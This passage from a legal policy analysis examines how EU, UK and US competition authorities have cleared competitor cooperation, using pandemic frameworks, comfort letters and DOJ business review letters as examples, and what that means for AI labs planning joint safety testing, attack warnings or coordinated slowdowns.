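The Commission was much less accommodating in the 2008 financial crisis. Monti (2020) recalls that Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, spoke of the need for "tough love". The Commission had little sympathy for struggling companies that wanted to restrict competition.

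On 8 April 2020 the European Commission published its *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* (2020), which covered shortages of essential products. The Commission said some cooperation raised no antitrust concerns if companies took ordinary precautions. For example, a trade association or independent adviser could combine companies' production figures, identify likely shortages and ask each company privately whether it could help, without showing any company another's individual figures.

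The Commission also allowed competitors to go further and coordinate which factory made which medicine, which would normally be a problem under EU law. They had to meet three conditions:

- The cooperation was necessary to actually increase output in the most efficient way.
- It was temporary.
- It went no further than strictly necessary to prevent or relieve the shortage.

Companies had to keep records for the Commission. Encouragement from a public authority counted in their favour, and temporary cooperation was allowed if an authority made an "imperative request" for it in an urgent situation.

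AI labs could use the first, more limited model even without an emergency, because the Commission based it on its ordinary guidelines. An independent body could collect reports of a new attack, ask each lab in confidence whether its models were vulnerable, and publish only the combined results. This would work less well when engineers at two labs need to examine the same flaw together.

The Commission issued its first comfort letter the same day, in response to a 6 April submission from Medicines for Europe, an association of drug manufacturers. The two sides had also exchanged explanations before that date. Hospitals were running short of sedatives and other medicines for patients on ventilators, and the Commission's health department had asked manufacturers to discuss working together. The manufacturers wanted to predict demand, identify spare capacity and stocks, and adjust which factories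 made which medicines.

The European Commission's comfort letter (2020) required the manufacturers to admit any manufacturer that wanted to join, keep minutes and share copies of their agreements with the Commission. They could exchange confidential information only where indispensable. The association or another third party would collect their data and give participants only combined figures. The Commission provided a controlled forum for any necessary sensitive discussions. The letter didn't cover discussions of prices, and the participants agreed not to raise prices by more than their costs justified. The cooperation had to end once the risk of shortages had passed.

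This letter also covered companies that joined later, which a US business review letter does not. AI labs would find that useful because a new developer can become important within a year.

The European Commission issued only one more letter under the framework, in March 2021, for an event that brought companies together to solve problems in vaccine production. The Commission withdrew the framework on 3 October 2022, the day it adopted its current notice on informal guidance, according to its *Antitrust rules and coronavirus*. Companies facing a new health emergency would now have to use that notice, which has no fast track.

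### The British approach

The CMA relied mainly on general guidance. On 25 March 2020 the CMA (2020) promised not to act against temporary cooperation that was necessary to avoid a shortage or secure supplies, was clearly in the public interest, benefited consumers, dealt with critical problems caused by the pandemic, and lasted no longer than those problems required. It warned companies against using the crisis as cover for other collusion, such as large retailers excluding smaller rivals from joint efforts.

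The CMA also explained how it would apply the exemption in section 9 of the Competition Act during the pandemic. To decide whether a restriction was indispensable, it would mainly ask whether companies could reasonably consider their cooperation necessary, given the circumstances and the little time they had to look for alternatives. It would even accept a smaller range of products in shops if that was necessary to avoid shortages. This reasonableness test would be helpful for judging how AI labs respond to a serious attack, since nobody can prove within a day that a joint response was the least restrictive option.

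The CMA offered individual advice only on critically important questions, and only if it had enough staff. It couldn't protect companies from private lawsuits. It has since withdrawn its COVID-19 guidance.

Ministers could go further, because the Competition Act lets them exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They made three exclusion orders at 1 pm on 27 March 2020 and had put them before Parliament by 2.45 pm. One was the *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, which, according to the law firm Birketts, let retailers and suppliers coordinate their response to a surge in demand. The others covered health services for patients in England and ferries across the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the mainland. A fourth order, for dairy products, followed on 30 April.

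The government ended the dairy order in September 2020, the first groceries order in October, and the orders for ferries and health services in July 2021. But in December 2020 it brought back the groceries exclusion with a second order, which lasted from January to July 2021. Unlike the first, this order did not have "coronavirus" in its title.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Suppose a lab discovers an attack that defeats the safeguards on every leading model, and wants engineers from several companies to work on a fix that week. An ordinary US business review would take far too long, but the pandemic showed that authorities can answer much faster, even about sensitive technical information. The labs could promise not to discuss prices, to stop once they had fixed the flaw, and to give the most sensitive details only to a government body. Their work wouldn't reduce output, and a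 quick fix might let them keep their models on the market.

The pandemic is harder to use in defense of a coordinated slowdown. The best argument for one is probably the argument the DOJ accepted from the hair braiders, that a short restriction can prevent a longer interruption. If a serious AI accident would lead governments to shut models down, a few months of extra testing might let customers get more from AI in the long run.

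But the braiders' association was small, its advice was voluntary, and the virus had obviously disrupted salons. An agreement among the leading labs would cover most of the market and would do little unless it were binding. Its benefit would depend on preventing an accident that might never happen. The authorities also allowed emergency cooperation mainly to increase supply, and specifically warned companies not to restrict supply. An agreement to delay new models would restrict it.

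Another difference is who decides there is an emergency. By the time the DOJ cleared the medical distributors, the president had declared a national emergency and more than 4,500 Americans had died. Officials could check the danger for themselves, and they decided where supplies were most needed. In AI, officials would depend heavily on the developers for information about the danger. The developers may be sincere, but an enforcer can't safely assume so, because they could profit from weaker competition.

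A formal request from a government body would help with this problem. The 1993 tobacco letter suggests that such a request can help even without an emergency, at least for work on common tests. But for labs to qualify for the immunity that the DOJ described in 2020, an agency would also have to supervise their work. An official's general encouragement to take safety seriously wouldn't be enough.

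Time limits would also be harder to set for AI. A mask shortage ends when hospitals have enough, while the risks of AI may grow with each new model. Labs could renew a one-year arrangement indefinitely, and their staff would get used to working with competitors. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) raised the same worry about the medical distributors, that companies in concentrated markets might find it easier to coordinate after the crisis. Labs could reduce this risk by tying the end of the permission to a particular event, such as the release of a fix, instead of to AI risk in general.

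The DOJ called its expedited reviews "necessarily less thorough" than ordinary ones. Relying on a less thorough review was a reasonable risk when DOJ lawyers were sitting in on the meetings and the plan was to deliver more masks. The risk would be greater with a request about unreleased AI models, because such a request would be much harder to judge in a week.

Labs could avoid some of that pressure by asking before an emergency. They could submit a standing plan for responding to serious attacks and accidents, setting out who may talk to whom, what they may share and when they must stop. The DOJ could take its usual few months to review it, and the labs would need a seven-day answer only for something the plan didn't cover.

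## How much legal protection does a favourable answer give?

A favourable answer mainly protects a company from the authority that gave it. Courts don't have to follow it, and customers, US states and foreign authorities can still bring their own cases. The authority can usually change its position too, and the consequences for a company that relied on the earlier answer vary by authority.

| Answer | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Facts it depends on | If the authority changes its mind |
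|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ business review letter | Nobody; it only states an intention | No guaranteed period | What the applicants disclosed, and how the plan works in practice | The DOJ can sue, and doesn't promise a warning |
| FTC opinion from the Commission | The Commission, towards applicants who relied on it in good faith | Until the Commission revokes it | All relevant facts, complete and accurate | The Commission gives notice, and won't act over past conduct if the applicant promptly stops |
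| FTC staff opinion | Nobody | Until the FTC rescinds it | What the applicant told the staff | The Commission can start a case |
| European Commission guidance letter | The Commission, in principle, and only on fines | Until the facts materially change, or a date in the letter | Accurate and truthful information | The Commission can open a case without first revoking the letter |
| CMA guidance on an environmental agreement | The CMA, only on fines | No general time limit | No important information withheld | The CMA can still investigate and end the agreement |

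### What the US agencies promise

Formally, the DOJ promises very little. It states its enforcement intention as of the day it signs the letter, and under the regulation it stays "completely free" to bring any case it later thinks the public interest requires. It also reserves the right to sue if a plan proves anticompetitive in operation. Suppose two AI labs got a letter for a testing scheme that kept the results away from their product teams. If engineers then routinely passed the results to those teams, the letter would give the labs little protection.

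The Division's record is more reassuring, because it has never prosecuted a company that got a favourable letter after full disclosure. The Department of Justice confirmed in 2020 that this was still true. White & Case's *DOJ Antitrust Division quietly walks back prior administration-era support* describes a favourable letter as de facto immunity from DOJ prosecution. But the Division has little reason to write favourable letters about anything that resembles a cartel, so its record is a weak guide to how it would treat companies whose plan later came to look like one.

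The FTC makes a firmer promise than the DOJ, at least when the commissioners themselves give the advice. They can revoke it if the public interest requires, but the FTC must notify the applicant so that it can stop. The FTC won't proceed against an applicant for anything it did in good-faith reliance on the advice, as long as the applicant disclosed all the relevant facts and stopped promptly when told. If the FTC cleared a joint testing programme and revoked the advice eighteen months later, labs that had met these conditions would be safe from FTC action for those eighteen months, a promise they would not have with a DOJ letter.

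It may be unclear what stopping means, though. Labs can end the tests and delete the results, but their staff can't forget what they learned about a rival's model. The labs would benefit from proposing a definition in their request, for example by naming the people who will see the results and committing to keep them off product work for a fixed period.

A staff opinion comes without this protection. The Commission can rescind it and, where appropriate, start a case. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, for example, asked about expanding its rule on accountants' independence. Bloom (2010), an official in the FTC's Bureau of Competition, replied with the staff's usual wording, that they had no present intention to recommend that the FTC challenge the rule. This covers only what the staff expect to advise, and the commissioners don't have to take that advice. Staff write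 most FTC opinions, so most applicants get this weaker kind.

### What companies can rely on in Europe

The European Commission promises not to fine applicants who relied on its letter in good faith, but footnotes to its 2022 notice limit that promise. Applicants can't claim good faith if the facts behind the letter have materially changed, and the Commission can investigate the agreement and fine the applicants without first revoking the letter.

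Applicants therefore have to watch for changes themselves. With each new generation of models, AI labs would need to check whether their tests had begun to reveal something the request didn't mention. If so, they should go back to the Commission before continuing.

National courts can take the Commission's letter into account "as they see fit". This affects contracts as well as damages claims, because Article 101 makes a prohibited agreement void. If one lab sued another for leaking its test results, the other could argue that the testing contract was void, and the court could agree despite the letter.

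In *Schenker*, the leading case on mistaken reliance, 31 Austrian freight companies belonged to a group that agreed on prices for combined road and rail shipments. In 1996 Austria's Cartel Court declared the group a "minor cartel", which Austrian law allowed, and a law firm specialising in competition law took the same view. In 2007 European Commission officials made surprise visits to freight companies, and Austria's competition authority later brought a case against the group. A Vienna court found that the companies were not at fault because they had relied on the Cartel Court's order and their lawyers' advice.

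The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 18 June 2013 that a company can't escape a fine on the grounds that a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision led it to misjudge the law (*Legal advice given by a law firm*, 2013). EU law can protect a company's expectations only if the competent authority has given it "precise assurances". National authorities can't give such assurances about EU law because they have no power to decide that an agreement complies with it. In this case, the Austrian court had also considered only Austrian law.

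Competition lawyers were unhappy with the judgment. *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers* (2013) argues that companies may stop paying for advice that gives them no defence, and that the Court should have allowed some defence for those that took serious legal advice. European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) says the judgment appears to end individual guidance from national authorities.

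That prediction was too pessimistic, since Germany's competition authority gave the car companies its view on their negotiation group in 2024. But the judgment helps explain why the companies also wanted a letter from the European Commission. AI labs can learn a lot from talking to a national authority first, but they can't count on its answer to protect them from a fine under EU law.

It is less clear whether a Commission guidance letter counts as a precise assurance. Unlike national authorities, the Commission can decide that Article 101 doesn't apply to an agreement, but under its notice, guidance letters are not decisions and create no rights. A company fined despite a letter would have a respectable argument but might well lose.

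Under its Green Agreements Guidance, the CMA won't fine companies for an agreement they discussed with it beforehand if the CMA raised no concerns or the companies addressed any it raised. This holds even if the CMA later decides the agreement broke the law, provided the companies didn't withhold relevant information. The CMA can still make them end the agreement, and people who suffered a loss can still claim damages. This assurance covers only environmental agreements, so AI labs would have to ask the CMA for an equivalent one.

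### How the DOJ reversed itself on Wi-Fi patents

The best-documented reversal of a business review letter concerns the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose standards include Wi-Fi. IEEE asks companies that own patents essential to a standard to promise to license them at reasonable rates. Patent owners and manufacturers disagreed widely about what was reasonable. In one dispute over an IEEE standard, Motorola first asked Microsoft for $6 to $8 per Xbox, and the court set a rate of about 3.5 cents.

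In September 2014 IEEE asked the DOJ about a new patent policy. Under it, patent owners who had promised to license their patents at a reasonable rate could no longer get a court order to keep a product off the market, unless the manufacturer refused to take part in a court case over the terms or to comply with the result. The policy also recommended ways to calculate a reasonable rate, including one based on the smallest component that uses the patent. Critics thought that companies wanting lower royalties had taken over the process. The governors of IEEE's standards arm approved the policy by nine votes to three, on condition that the DOJ gave a favourable answer.

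The Antitrust Division gave IEEE a favourable answer on its patent policy on February 2, 2015. It thought the policy was unlikely to harm competition because companies would still negotiate each licence separately, patent owners could decline to make the licensing promise, and the policy fitted the direction of US case law. It added that it wasn't its job to judge whether IEEE had made the right choice.

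Many people still treated the letter as an endorsement. White & Case report that companies relied on it in licence negotiations over the next five years. According to the DOJ, South Korea's competition authority claimed in a 2017 decision against the chip maker Qualcomm that the DOJ supported IEEE's limits on court orders.

Later in 2017, Makan Delrahim became head of the Division. He worried less about patent owners overcharging and more about manufacturers refusing to pay. On September 10, 2020, he signed a supplement to the 2015 letter. The Division had never updated a business review letter before, and the Department of Justice called the supplement an "extraordinary step".

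In the supplement, the DOJ complained about how others had used the letter, but it also rejected much of the original analysis and wrote that the new letter would govern where the two differed. It cited recent court decisions, including one in Qualcomm's favour a month earlier, and signs that the policy was driving patent owners away. Owners declined to make the promise in 77% of the responses IEEE received about Wi-Fi patents between January 2016 and June 2019. Delrahim added in the DOJ's *Justice Department Updates 2015 Business Review Letter* that relying on the old analysis could harm competition.

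The DOJ encouraged IEEE to consider changing its policy and warned, more generally, that manufacturers acting together could impose anticompetitive rules. It didn't threaten to sue, but IEEE had less reason to feel secure than it had in 2015, even though it had done what it told the DOJ it would do.

Seven months later, under the Biden administration, the Division moved the supplement to the policy advocacy section of its website and removed a watermark from the 2015 letter. Richard Powers, the Division's acting head, called this a "return to previous practice" (Perlman, 2021, *Does DOJ's Rebranding Of Patent Policy Letter Hint At More?*). White & Case concluded that the 2015 letter was effectively back in force. But a copy of the letter from the Department of Justice (2015) has an electronic note directing readers to the announcement of the 2020 update, and it is unclear when the department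 added the note.

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, told Perlman that it would be bad if each new head of the Division withdrew letters they disagreed with. Kayvan Noroozi, a lawyer whose work the supplement cites, pointed out that the DOJ has no obvious way to correct or update an old letter. Both concerns are reasonable, because the regulation lets the Division change its mind but has no procedure for giving the company notice or a chance to respond.

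The dispute is still relevant to new applicants. Kallay, who invited companies to apply for business reviews again in July 2026, defended the supplement in *The DOJ 2020 Business Review Letter to IEEE* (2020) as having restored balance.

Four weeks after that invitation, the Division withdrew a favourable letter that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) had held since 1987. ISS is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, and the letter covered some of this work. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Withdraws 1987 Business Review Letter Issued to ISS* (2026) reports that the withdrawal came on August 5 and removed any assurance the letter had given. A&O Shearman's *DOJ withdraws longstanding business review letter issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* reports that it followed a December 2025 executive order on "politically-motivated" proxy advisers, which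 told several federal agencies to investigate the industry. In 2020, the DOJ had also raised concerns about competition among proxy advisers.

ISS kept its letter for 39 years, so a favourable answer can last a long time. But the company's experience suggests that a letter is less secure once the White House takes an interest in the industry, as it already has with AI. A lab that relies on a letter for a long-term programme should plan how to close the programme at short notice.

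### Who can still sue

Even if the DOJ never changes its mind, its letter doesn't bind courts or private litigants, as Morrison Foerster warns. State attorneys general don't have to defer to it either, and some are openly hostile to the department's current leadership. The Colorado Attorney General's *2026 ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting* (2026), a speech to antitrust lawyers in March, says the department's ability to enforce antitrust law is being destroyed. An office with that view is unlikely to drop a case because the DOJ has cleared the agreement. California, where several of the leading labs are based, has its own antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act.

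Private lawsuits are probably the larger financial risk. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act, people who lose money because of an antitrust violation can recover three times their loss, plus reasonable lawyers' fees.

Suppose some AI labs agree to delay their next models, and together they have a million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. A court finds the agreement unlawful and decides that it made a year's subscription worth 10% less.

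- The subscribers paid $240 million in total.
- They lost 10% of that, or $24 million.
- After trebling, the labs owe them $72 million.

With twenty million subscribers, the same assumptions would produce a bill of $1.44 billion. A favourable DOJ letter wouldn't reduce either figure.

The 10% is the weakest part of the calculation. The subscribers would have to show what the service would have been worth with a model that the labs never released, and the labs could reply that a rushed model might have been worse. But plaintiffs don't need to prove a large loss per person when there are millions of customers. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 rely on much the same theory of harm.

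Subscribers would find it harder to base a claim like this on joint safety testing than on a slowdown. They would need to show that exchanging test results had led to higher prices, slower releases or worse products, whereas a slowdown is meant to delay releases.

Each company in an unlawful agreement can also be liable for all of the damages. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to let an antitrust defendant recover part of the damages from the other participants. A small lab that joined a scheme with much larger rivals could therefore have to pay for losses suffered by those rivals' subscribers. Before joining, it should ask them for a written agreement on how to share any damages.

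Labs can reduce the risk of treble damages for some joint research, though not for a slowdown, by notifying the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Participants must then keep their notices up to date. For instance, one research group reported in the Federal Register (2026) that the University of Southern California and others had left, and promised to disclose all later changes in membership.

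Foreign authorities apply their own law, whatever the DOJ has said. European courts normally award only the actual loss, so damages may be smaller there, but the authorities can impose large fines and require changes to an agreement. A US letter may persuade a foreign official that the labs acted openly, but it isn't a defence.

### What a letter is still worth

Courts may give a letter considerable weight even though they don't have to. In *Matsushita v. Cinram* (2004), a federal court in Delaware considered antitrust claims about a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together. The DOJ had said in a business review letter that it didn't intend to challenge the pool. White & Case report that the letter "strongly persuaded" the court, which decided the antitrust claims without a trial.

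A letter may also deter some lawsuits. Lawyers for a class of consumers often get paid only if they win, so they have reason to avoid a case in which the defendants can show that the DOJ examined the plan and saw no problem. This would work best for a narrow programme with clear safeguards, because a judge could easily follow the DOJ's reasoning and the consumers' losses would be hard to find.

Applying also forces companies to design the plan carefully. Labs that want a letter have to write down who will see what information, then keep to that plan because the letter depends on those facts. This gives their compliance staff definite rules to enforce. A lab's board could also make its approval of a joint project conditional on a favourable answer from the DOJ, as IEEE's governors did. Executives would then find it harder to start early or quietly widen the project.

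The published request and letter let customers, smaller developers and researchers check what the labs have agreed to do. These documents can also help plaintiffs. To win under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must first prove that there was an agreement, and the request describes it in the companies' own words. The request may also contain the companies' estimates of market shares, which would help a plaintiff show that the companies have market power.

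The Department of Justice wants legal documents from applicants on its faster track, and these may include their lawyers' confidential advice. Most federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily shows such advice to the government can no longer keep it from private plaintiffs. Labs might do better to use the slower track and leave the advice out of their first submission, although the Department could still ask for it.

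Labs that asked the DOJ to clear an agreement would give plaintiffs a signed description of it, and even a favourable letter wouldn't stop a lawsuit. For joint testing, this risk is probably acceptable, because the labs would announce the programme anyway and the argument in court would be about its effects. For a slowdown, the main dispute might be whether the labs had an agreement at all, and their request would be evidence that they did.

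## Why did the United States withdraw its general guidance on competitor collaboration, and what is replacing it?

In December 2024, the DOJ and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors because the officials then in charge considered them outdated and thought companies might rely on them too heavily. The agencies asked the public for advice on replacement guidelines in February 2026, but as of early December no draft or final version appears to have been published.

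With general guidance, unlike a business review letter, an AI lab doesn't have to describe its plans to the government or wait months for an answer. A lab that joins a project late can also use it. The old guidelines still matter because much of the argument about new ones is over which parts to bring back.

### How the 2000 guidelines worked

The FTC and DOJ's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained how the agencies would examine an agreement between rivals. The agencies would first decide whether it was a type that almost always raises prices or reduces output. If so, they would treat it as per se illegal, unless it was reasonably necessary to a real joint project in which the companies combined money, technology or other assets to benefit consumers. Merely coordinating decisions about output didn't count as such a project.

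One of the examples closely resembles a coordinated slowdown. In it, three battery makers can each produce a flashlight battery that lasts 100 years. Each would profit from launching it first, but they would earn less overall if all three sold it. They agree to keep using a copper part that the new battery can't use, so none of them launches it. The agencies would probably have challenged this agreement as per se illegal.

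AI labs that agreed to hold back a more capable model would be doing so for a different reason, to prevent accidents. But the agencies rejected any defence that competition itself is unreasonable, and the labs' argument could easily sound like that defence.

If an agreement wasn't per se illegal, the agencies applied the rule of reason, in roughly these steps:

1. They looked at the agreement's purpose and any harm it had already done. They could stop here if the companies clearly lacked the market power to do damage, or bring a challenge if the harm was obvious.
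2. Otherwise, they usually defined the markets affected and calculated the companies' shares.
3. They considered how freely the companies could still compete, what sensitive information might leak, how long the agreement would last, and whether new competitors could enter in time to prevent harm.
4. If harm still looked likely, the companies had to show benefits that the agencies could verify, and that no practical and significantly less restrictive plan could achieve.
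5. The agencies weighed the benefits against the harm.

The agencies gave delayed benefits less weight because those benefits are harder to predict. This would have weakened the case of labs that mainly argued that joint testing might prevent an accident several years later. The labs would have had a stronger case if they had pointed to flaws that the tests would help them fix before the next release.

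The agencies regarded most joint research as good for competition and accepted that it often requires companies to share technical knowledge. They worried more about companies sharing current and future plans than old information, and more about individual companies' data than combined figures. They also suggested safeguards, such as keeping marketing staff out of a joint research project. The guidance would have helped two labs planning to test each other's unreleased models, but it would not have given them a clear answer.

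The guidelines would have helped even less with the safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because a footnote excluded possible harm from standard setting and possible harm to rivals outside a collaboration.

### The two safety zones

Companies could avoid most of this analysis if their plan fell within a safety zone. Under the general zone, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together had no more than 20% of each market in which it might affect competition.

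Under the research zone, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration over its effects on innovation if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. Each effort needed the specialised resources and the incentive to do closely similar research.

Suppose six labs, A to F, supply the whole market for advanced AI models, with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 12%, 7% and 6%. All six can develop the next generation of models. Some of them set up a joint testing programme that sells nothing.

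| Labs taking part | Combined share | Research efforts outside | General zone | Research zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 13% | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| D, E and F | 25% | 3 | No | Yes |
| A and B | 55% | 4 | No | Yes |
| A, B, C and D | 87% | 2 | No | No |

The agencies would not ordinarily have objected to the effect of A and B's programme on research into future models. But they could have objected to its effect on sales of existing models, because the two labs have far more than 20% of that market.

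The research zone also depended on how comparable the rivals' research efforts were. The FTC and DOJ considered each effort's size, timing, and access to money and skilled staff. If they decided that E and F were too far behind to count, A and B would have only two comparable rivals left and would lose the zone's protection.

Neither safety zone covered agreements that were per se illegal, so labs couldn't have used them for a joint delay. The Department of Justice has explained that the agencies could still challenge conduct within a zone, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Private plaintiffs could sue regardless of the zones.

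### The withdrawals of 2023 and 2024

The agencies started by withdrawing guidance on health care. In February 2023 the Antitrust Division withdrew three policy statements from 1993, 1996 and 2011. DOJ's *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* describes them as "overly permissive" on some subjects, including information sharing. In July the FTC voted 3–0 to withdraw the 1996 and 2011 statements. It called much of their content outdated and said it would judge health care cases individually.

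Companies in other industries had also used these statements. For example, the limits that the law firm Venable gives for the age and sources of data exchanged by trade associations match a safety zone in the 1996 statement.

The agencies withdrew the general guidelines on December 11, 2024, a few weeks before President Biden left office. The FTC vote was 3–2. The DOJ and FTC's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) gives several reasons:

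- Courts had decided many important cases since 2000, including *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), on limits that college sports placed on athletes' benefits.
- The guidelines relied on other policy documents that were no longer in effect.
- They risked creating safe harbours "that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes".
- Their methods of analysis were out of date.
- They didn't cover newer developments such as AI and pricing algorithms.

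The agencies offered no new guidelines and encouraged companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead. Bedoya (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, defended the withdrawal, arguing that the FTC would be failing in its duty to educate businesses if it left flawed guidance in place for them to rely on.

The two dissenting commissioners had different objections. Holyoak (2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*) complained that the agencies were leaving businesses "grasping in the dark" and pointed out that many don't have an antitrust lawyer on call. She also argued that if statutes and cases were enough, the FTC wouldn't need any guidance documents.

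Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to the timing of the withdrawal. He thought the Commission should review its guidance from time to time, but not 40 days before a new president took office. Ferguson, who is now the FTC's chairman, did not defend the guidelines' content, so his dissent is weak evidence that he would restore them as they were.

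Bedoya replied that commissioners were "not on vacation" and that he looked forward to working with the new administration on new guidance.

I think the majority had a good case for revising the guidelines but a poor one for withdrawing them without a replacement. The DOJ and FTC conceded that some parts might still describe the law accurately, and they could have kept those parts while they revised the rest. The point about AI is an especially weak reason for withdrawal, because withdrawing the guidelines in December 2024 left AI developers who already had too little guidance with even less.

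The largest labs probably lost little in practice, though. They were already too big for the general zone, and they can afford lawyers who know the case law. They mainly lost the research zone and an official document their lawyers could cite when a cautious executive asked whether joint research was allowed.

### The cybersecurity statement that survived

The DOJ and FTC kept their 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which the DOJ later applied to the TruSTAR platform. They still stand by the statement's conclusion that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, according to a footnote in their withdrawal notice. There is no sign that they have changed or withdrawn the statement since.

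The cybersecurity statement was meant for companies that hesitated to share technical information, such as alerts or the "signatures" that identify a particular attack, with competitors. When the agencies issued it, the FTC confirmed that the DOJ's analysis in the electricity industry's letter of 2000 was still current. But the agencies referred readers to the 2000 guidelines for their general approach to information sharing, so companies now have the statement without the document that explained its reasoning.

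AI developers can use the statement when they share information about ordinary cyberattacks on their systems. It is less clear whether the statement covers flaws in the models themselves, such as a series of prompts that makes several companies' models explain how to build malicious software. Like the DOJ's two letters on security information, the statement fits a warning about such a flaw much better than it fits test results for an unreleased model.

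### The inquiry of February 2026

The agencies opened their joint inquiry on February 23, 2026, under docket number ATR-2026-0001. At the launch, Ferguson extended his criticism of the withdrawal from its timing to its effect on "millions of businesses", according to CCIA (2026), a technology trade association.

The agencies asked whether they should issue new guidance and which technologies and kinds of collaboration it should cover. They asked specifically about joint licensing, pricing algorithms and data sharing, according to comments from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026), a research group.

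*Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) gives April 24 as the deadline for comments. At least one comment on AI is dated May 21, so the agencies presumably extended the deadline.

US and European views on joint licensing can differ widely. The European Commission cleared the carmakers' plan to negotiate patent licences together in July 2025. ICLE's answer on joint licensing reports that a senior DOJ official called the Commission's support "unfortunate" and warned that a similar group would probably be per se unlawful in the United States. AI labs shouldn't assume that a plan cleared by one authority will be acceptable to the other.

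### What the comments proposed for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, made the most direct request. It wants the new guidelines to include a safe harbour for cooperation on both AI safety (whether a system behaves as intended) and AI security (whether someone can compromise it). The institute hopes companies will deal with more risks themselves, which would reduce the need for heavy regulation.

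It also calls on the agencies to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover attacks on AI models. Its examples, from a Frontier Model Forum paper, include jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's other examples are harder to classify. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies such as Google and Microsoft a preview of its Mythos model for defensive security work. The institute acknowledges that some antitrust experts think the project may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Some of the participating companies also compete with Anthropic, so a safe harbour for "security" would need to specify what they may do with the model besides look for weaknesses.

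Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, raises a similar difficulty. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models this way on an industrial scale, and promised to help companies coordinate against it. ICLE cites a Bloomberg report from the same month that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about distillation but were unsure how much the law allowed.

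This is better evidence of legal uncertainty than most of the evidence in the comments, because it concerns a specific project. For safety cooperation in general, both groups rely on Felstead's 2026 article and on Anthropic's requests for clarity, which go back to at least 2023. But companies that fight distillation are also protecting their products from cheaper imitations, so the agencies would have good reason to ask whether such cooperation belongs in a safe harbour for security.

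Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, worries most about beneficial projects that companies abandon because they fear a lawsuit. In a new industry, nobody can see what those projects would have produced. Abbott is now at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, but his comment doesn't represent its official position.

His proposed safe harbours include research ventures that stop short of commercial development, and standards with objective technical and safety goals. The cooperation he considers useful includes joint methods for testing models and reporting incidents. He would also let companies cooperate to keep models from producing dangerous content, as long as they don't use safety as a pretext for a cartel.

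Abbott would give no protection to agreements that simply limit output, or to exchanges of sensitive information that a project doesn't need. An agreement only to delay new models would therefore fall outside his safe harbours. Joint testing before release could qualify, particularly if the labs used an independent administrator or a secure facility to control who saw the results.

ICLE would restore the general safe harbour for collaborations with a market share of up to 20% and add one for joint research of up to 25%, modelled on EU rules. Companies that outgrow the limit after starting a project would have two years to adjust. ICLE argues that the 2024 majority misunderstood safe harbours, which tell companies how the agencies plan to use their resources but don't change the law. That seems right, although a company could still mistake an enforcement policy for legal protection.

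In the six-lab example, a 25% limit would cover D, E and F, whose combined share is exactly 25%, but A and B would still be far above it. ICLE's proposal would therefore mostly help smaller AI developers, even though it cites the OpenAI and Anthropic tests as an example of cooperation that legal uncertainty may be holding back. Those two labs would need a safe harbour like Abbott's, which is based on what the labs do together.

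**Andreessen Horowitz's exclusion of large firms.** Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so it has a financial stake in rules that favour small developers. It is also the most wary of giving large companies a safe harbour. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues that losing the guidelines hurt startups most, because big companies can pay lawyers to review each project and have often continued to collaborate anyway.

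The firm wants safe harbours for shared AI tests, open technical standards, and sharing information about attacks on models and misuse of them. But it would exclude companies with market power in highly concentrated industries, and groups of companies with a substantial share of such an industry. It worries that large companies would use joint standards to shut out smaller ones.

Andreessen Horowitz suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of every company's market share. The six-lab example has an index of 2,154 (900 + 625 + 400 + 144 + 49 + 36), and the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Labs A and B would almost certainly be too large for a safe harbour, while E and F could probably still use one.

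This suits a concern about collusion among the largest labs better than it suits AI safety, because the labs with the most capable models are probably the ones whose warnings and test results matter most. The firm says cooperation outside the safe harbour should get ordinary rule-of-reason treatment, so the largest labs would be no worse off than they are now. But they would get no extra certainty, even for sharing a warning about an attack.

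I'd prefer the agencies to treat attack warnings and joint testing separately. They could let developers of any size exchange technical warnings about attacks, with limits on what else they discuss, and keep a market-share limit for joint testing of unreleased models. The largest labs could then ask for individual guidance on their testing plans.

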